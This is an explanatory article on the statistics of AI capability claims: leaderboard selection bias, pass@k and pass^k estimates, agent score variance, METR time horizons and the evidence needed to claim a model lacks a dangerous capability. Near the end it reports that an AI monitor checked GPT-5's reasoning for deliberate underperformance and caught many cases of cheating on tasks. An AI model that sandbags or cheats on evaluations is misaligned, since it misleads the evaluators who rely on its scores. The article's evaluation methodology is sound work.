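Leaderboards have the same problem, with models in place of prompts. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of the tasks, found the winner on that set, and compared its score there with its score on all 500. After scaling the difference to the full benchmark, they estimated that the joint leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less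 than 0.9 points.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues picked the leader on half of the tasks and scored it on the other half. Over 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

### Eight successes in ten runs

The unbiased estimators of pass@k and pass^k can also mislead a reader who applies them to a single item. If a model succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, but a true success rate of 0.8 would give 0.8⁸, or 16.8%.

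Both figures are correct. The first is the chance that eight different runs, picked at random from these ten, all succeeded. There are 45 ways to pick eight runs, and only one avoids both failures. The second is the chance that eight new runs will all succeed if the success rate is exactly 0.8.

If the true rate is 0.8, a test with ten runs can turn out as follows:

| Successes | Probability | Estimate of pass^8 |
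|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 100% |
| 9 | 0.268 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.302 | 2.2% |
| 7 or fewer | 0.322 | 0% |

These estimates average exactly 16.8% when weighted by their probabilities, although no single test gives that figure. The estimator is therefore suitable for averaging over many items. The plug-in estimate, (c/n)⁸, averages 28.7% when weighted the same way, although it looks more sensible for 8 successes out of 10.

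*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. That is a prediction about new runs, and ten runs are far too few to make it precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.44 to 0.97, which puts pass^8 between 0.2% and 82%. If every success rate was equally plausible before the test, the probability that the next eight runs all succeed is 17%.

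The same caution applies to a result from Agarwal and colleagues. On a task about refunds, an agent's success rate over 16 runs was 0.88 to 0.94, depending on the simulated customer's personality, and the estimate of pass^8 was 0.23 to 0.50. The highest figures, 0.94 and 0.50, correspond to one failure in 16 runs, which is compatible with a pass^8 between about 0.06 and 0.99. Agarwal and colleagues are more careful in another experiment, where they give an interval of 0.14 to 0.69 for 3 successes in 8 runs and call the figure provisional.

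If every run succeeds, or none does, the usual formula for the standard error gives zero. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that a standard error of zero doesn't establish a success rate of exactly 1 or 0. Ten successes in ten runs give an estimated pass^8 of 100%, but at the lower bound of 0.74 on the success rate, pass^8 is only 9%.

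### How much agent scores vary between runs

A benchmark score averages over many items, so it is much more stable than the result for one item, but it still changes from run to run. This variation matters most for *agents*, models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each model was run with two *scaffolds*, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and at two temperatures. Every combination ran ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

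The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Even at temperature zero, one model's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. On one task, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens, after which one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". They then searched for the relevant code in different ways, and only the second solved the task.

The gap between the best and worst runs tends to grow with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of variation between runs. Its median was 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with this standard deviation, each agent needs about 36 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point improvement at the 5% significance level. A two-point improvement needs nine runs and a five-point improvement needs two. They recommend using several runs, calculating the number in advance,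 and reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside the average.

More runs give a more precise score for those 500 tasks, but they can't remove the uncertainty about other tasks of the same kind. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the 500 tasks are a random sample of such tasks, the standard error for the wider population is about 2.1 points after one run. Unlimited runs would only reduce it to about 1.5 points.

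Milletarì and Kundu built their framework, published in November 2026, around this distinction. It has three levels: scenarios such as retail or banking, tasks within each scenario, and repeated attempts at each task. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error for the wider population was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5. They add that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

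They recommend reporting the average success rate, pass@k and pass^k together, with uncertainty estimates and enough detail about individual tasks to reveal any that got worse. They applied this to an open model, Qwen-3.8-27B, before and after reinforcement learning on business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the scenario, but the differences in pass@5 and pass@20 were inconclusive.

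In banking, the observed success rate rose on 69 tasks, fell on 28 and stayed the same on 7. Many of these changes could be due to chance. If a task's true success rate were 0.5 both before and after training, the number of successes in 20 attempts would still differ between the two versions 87% of the time. Milletarì and Kundu found statistically significant changes on 46 of the 104 tasks.

Their framework has no separate level for prompts. A prompt's wording is part of the task or, with a simulated user, part of the variation between attempts. To support a claim about most prompts, a tester would have to add that level with a crossed design and randomly drawn prompts.

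## Which claim each use depends on

How much testing a capability claim needs depends on what the model will be used for. A mathematician who wants a proof needs the model to succeed only once, while an airline that lets a model handle refunds needs it to succeed almost every time, however customers phrase their requests.

### One proof that passes the checker

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the proof was ready on 18 October and a version in Lean followed a day later. Lean is a language in which software can check every step of a proof. For this one item, the result establishes the weakest reading of "can":

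Some prompt succeeded on some sample: ∃x ∃s: S(x, s).

One valid proof is enough for anyone who wants the conjecture proved, because the model doesn't have to do it again. Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to recognise the successful sample, which is the usual difficulty with pass@k. The winner's curse doesn't matter here either, because a valid proof stays valid however many other attempts failed. But success here requires only validity, and a model can produce a valid proof without explaining it well. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

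A model might succeed at a task by luck, unless the task is too difficult for that. Kenny's example of such a task, which Mandelkern quotes, is pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls.

A rough calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each succeeds independently with the same probability, and one wrong step ruins it. If 10,000 attempts produce at least one proof, the success rate for the whole proof is at least about five in a million, at 95% confidence. Even that low rate requires the model to get each step right at least about 89% of the time. Spelling "seize" by guesswork takes only one step, so a single success there is compatible with having no skill.

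Unlike the tightrope walker, the model can fail and then try 9,999 more times. A proof can't show how many attempts failed, whether other wordings of the prompt would have worked, or how the model would do on another problem.

An earlier release is a better guide to how the model would do on other problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given the model. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result with failures included was about eleven times that.

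Other users may not get even that rate. The 6 October results came from an internal model, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and Leech and colleagues found the prompts for only ten of the results. For an earlier proof about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

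Special access is sometimes unnecessary. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a commentator who pointed out that two other models, Sol and Fable, had since proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Their users had the advantage of knowing that a model could solve the problem.

### Service that nobody supervises

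In an unattended service, customers write the prompts, the model's first output takes effect, and nobody checks it. The company depends on a much stronger claim:

For nearly every request, nearly all the wordings that customers use succeed on nearly all samples.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but not an acceptable replacement for a person. Someone who reviews every output can reject a bad one and ask again, so an assistant often needs to succeed only once in a few samples.

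Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One set had 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the other had the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after an audit found errors in the other 24. They measured consistency by running each task five times with the same wording, and prompt robustness by using five paraphrases of each task written by GPT-4o.

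Consistency was low for all the models. Prompt robustness varied widely, and the newest models were generally a little better. Most models still performed well when the researchers made their tools fail 20% of the time, so rewording a request could reduce performance more than a technical fault. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability.

The consistency scores are probably too high. With five runs, an item with a success rate of 0.5 should score 0, but the estimate averages 0.2, because five runs can never split evenly and sometimes all agree by chance. Rabanser and colleagues also set the temperature to zero where they could, which removes most of the sampling variation. They found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest this is because large models have more ways to approach a task. It may also be partly because small models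 fail more consistently, which raises the score too.

Even perfect scores on both measures would not establish the claim the company needs, because neither tests whether the model would succeed nearly every time on each new wording.

The wordings also differ from one company to another. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that reliability belongs to a model together with a particular use of it. Zhao borrows the term *operational profile* from software engineering for how often each input occurs. If w(x) is the share of requests that arrive as prompt x, then

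failure rate = Σₓ w(x)(1 − p(x)).

Suppose a model's success rate is 0.99 for "cancel my subscription" and 0.80 for "end my plan". At a company where 95% of customers write the first, about 2% of requests fail. At a second company, where customers are evenly split between the two, 10.5% fail. The chance that 20 requests in a row all succeed is 67% at the first company and 11% at the second, although both use the same model.

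Zhao also separates testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often they will matter. Looking for faults means finding some prompt that fails, but the company needs to know how much of its traffic consists of such prompts. In a classic study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

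By the same reasoning, a wording that always fails hardly matters to a service if customers almost never use it, unless even one failure would do too much harm. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could still have a high average.

Users can also disagree about what counts as success. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two models with the highest scores on its index of general capability.

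Zhao's paper proposes a research programme and contains no new data from a deployed service. Its central point, that two groups of users can get different failure rates from one model, follows from the formula without such data.

### What "half" means in a time horizon

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are getting harder to measure as models improve.

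"50% success" could mean that the model always completes half of the tasks, or that it completes every task in half of its runs. The truth is somewhere in between, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its results on tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours support three quite different figures:

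| Reading | Share |
|---|---|
| Tasks on which some run succeeds | about two-thirds |
| Successes over all tasks and runs | about half |
| Tasks on which every run succeeds | about one-third |

Success in every run is weak evidence of a high success rate, since METR usually makes six to eight runs per task. Six successes in six runs show only that the success rate is at least 0.61, at 95% confidence.

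The horizon itself can't distinguish these patterns. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes how it fits a curve for each model,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit uses only the share of runs that succeeded on each task. If two tasks have the same length and weight, the curve comes out the same whether the model always solves one and never the other, or solves each in half of its runs.

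Prompts enter through METR's preparation. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, where it chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures, and then runs a separate set of test tasks. Because the test tasks are new, this choice doesn't inflate the score. But METR repeats the tasks without trying many wordings of each, so the horizon is not evidence about most prompts. In full, the claim is roughly this:

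With a scaffold that METR chose on other tasks, half of all task-and-run pairs at this length succeed.

At an 80% threshold, GPT-5's time horizon drops from 2 hours 17 minutes to 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted by the forum user tdko. Claude Opus 4.6's drops from 12 hours to a little over one hour.

The higher threshold also supports a stronger claim. By the earlier rule for grids, an overall success rate of at least 75% guarantees that most tasks succeed on most runs. So if the curve is accurate, "Most tasks succeed on most runs" is true of GPT-5 at 25 minutes. It need not be true at 2 hours 17 minutes, where the model might fail slightly more than half its runs on most tasks and make up for it by succeeding more often on a few others.

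The 80% figure is less trustworthy, however. Two parameters determine the whole curve, so results on hard tasks affect the estimate for easy ones, and vice versa. When METR replaced every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within that range, so a small change in the success rate could move the horizon a long way.

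Neither threshold is high enough for much unattended work. In a January post on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that a model's horizon doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to it, because some are worth automating only at 98% success or more. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't report such figures, which it estimates would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, no model could exceed 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

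The choice of items matters as much as the threshold. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For operating a computer by sight, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google about their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

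### "The model can't do this"

Developers publish a system card with a new model, a report on its tests and risks, and their safety frameworks tie precautions to whether the model has certain dangerous capabilities. A statement that it lacks one denies the reading that a single checked proof establishes:

No prompt succeeds on any sample: ∀x ∀s: not S(x, s).

This is almost never literally true, because nearly any text has some tiny probability. The useful version sets a threshold τ and requires p(x) < τ for every prompt x that a malicious user might find.

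The threshold must be lower if that user can recognise a success. Someone looking for a flaw in software can test each attempt, much as Lean tests a proof. If they can make 1,000 attempts, the model's success rate per attempt must be below about 1 in 100,000 to keep their chance of any success below 1%. Someone who needs a slow and expensive experiment to check each attempt gains far less from a model that is occasionally right.

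To show directly that a model's success rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 samples without a success, and that would cover only one prompt. Average accuracy can't replace this test, because an average of 1% over 100 prompts could include one prompt that works every time. An average over samples can mislead in the same way. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 succeeded in half of its attempts on average, but a user who could try several times and recognise a success would have succeeded on about two-thirds of the tasks.

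The relevant scores are therefore pass@k for a large k and the success rate of the best prompt. Both depend on *elicitation*, which means choosing a model's prompts, tools and scaffold to get its best performance. A report that no attempt succeeded should specify who did the elicitation, how long they spent, which tools the model had, and how many samples they drew. Without those details, a reader can't distinguish a model that failed after an expert worked on it for a month from one that failed on the first prompt anyone tried.

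Testers can miss a capability even when they try hard to find it. Before August 2026, a tester might well have concluded that Sol and Fable couldn't solve the open problem. The models later solved it in a chat window, because by then people knew which question to ask.

Testers can learn more from each failure by choosing an easier item. A model can't complete a dangerous task more often than it completes any step the task requires. This reverses Kenny's tightrope example. Failing to cross Niagara with a wheelbarrow is little evidence about a person's balance, but someone who keeps falling off a kerb can't make the crossing. The argument stops working once models can do the easy steps, so testers then have to test harder ones.

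A model might also fail because it isn't trying. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would discard such outputs, but someone first has to identify them. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning before the model's release, which helped METR conclude that it was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which would have made the scores too high. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions then made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

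This kind of evidence complements the counts of successes and failures. More failed samples can't show that a model was trying, and outside testers can't learn from samples alone whether the developer has a better way of prompting it. But METR's conclusion relies partly on the developer's word, and METR expected the approach to need considerable further work as models improved.

### A fully stated claim

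A capability claim leaves little to guess if it fills every gap in this sentence:

"For at least [share] of [items], [some, or at least this share] of the prompts in [population], chosen by [whom, and how], succeed on at least [threshold] of samples, as estimated from [number] samples per prompt."

The model's version and settings belong in the claim too, since a change to either can make the evidence out of date. For the airline, the completed sentence might be:

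"For at least 95% of the kinds of refund request we received in October, at least 90% of the wordings our customers used, weighted by frequency, succeed on at least 99% of samples. We estimated this from 300 samples for each of 30 randomly drawn wordings."

The quantifiers run over items, then prompts, then samples, so each kind of request may have its own set of wordings that work, but every wording in that set must succeed on 99% of its own samples. If an engineer had tried 30 templates and kept the best, the sentence would begin "Some template, chosen by our engineer from 30, works for at least 95% of the kinds of refund request", and the airline would have to put every customer's message into that template.
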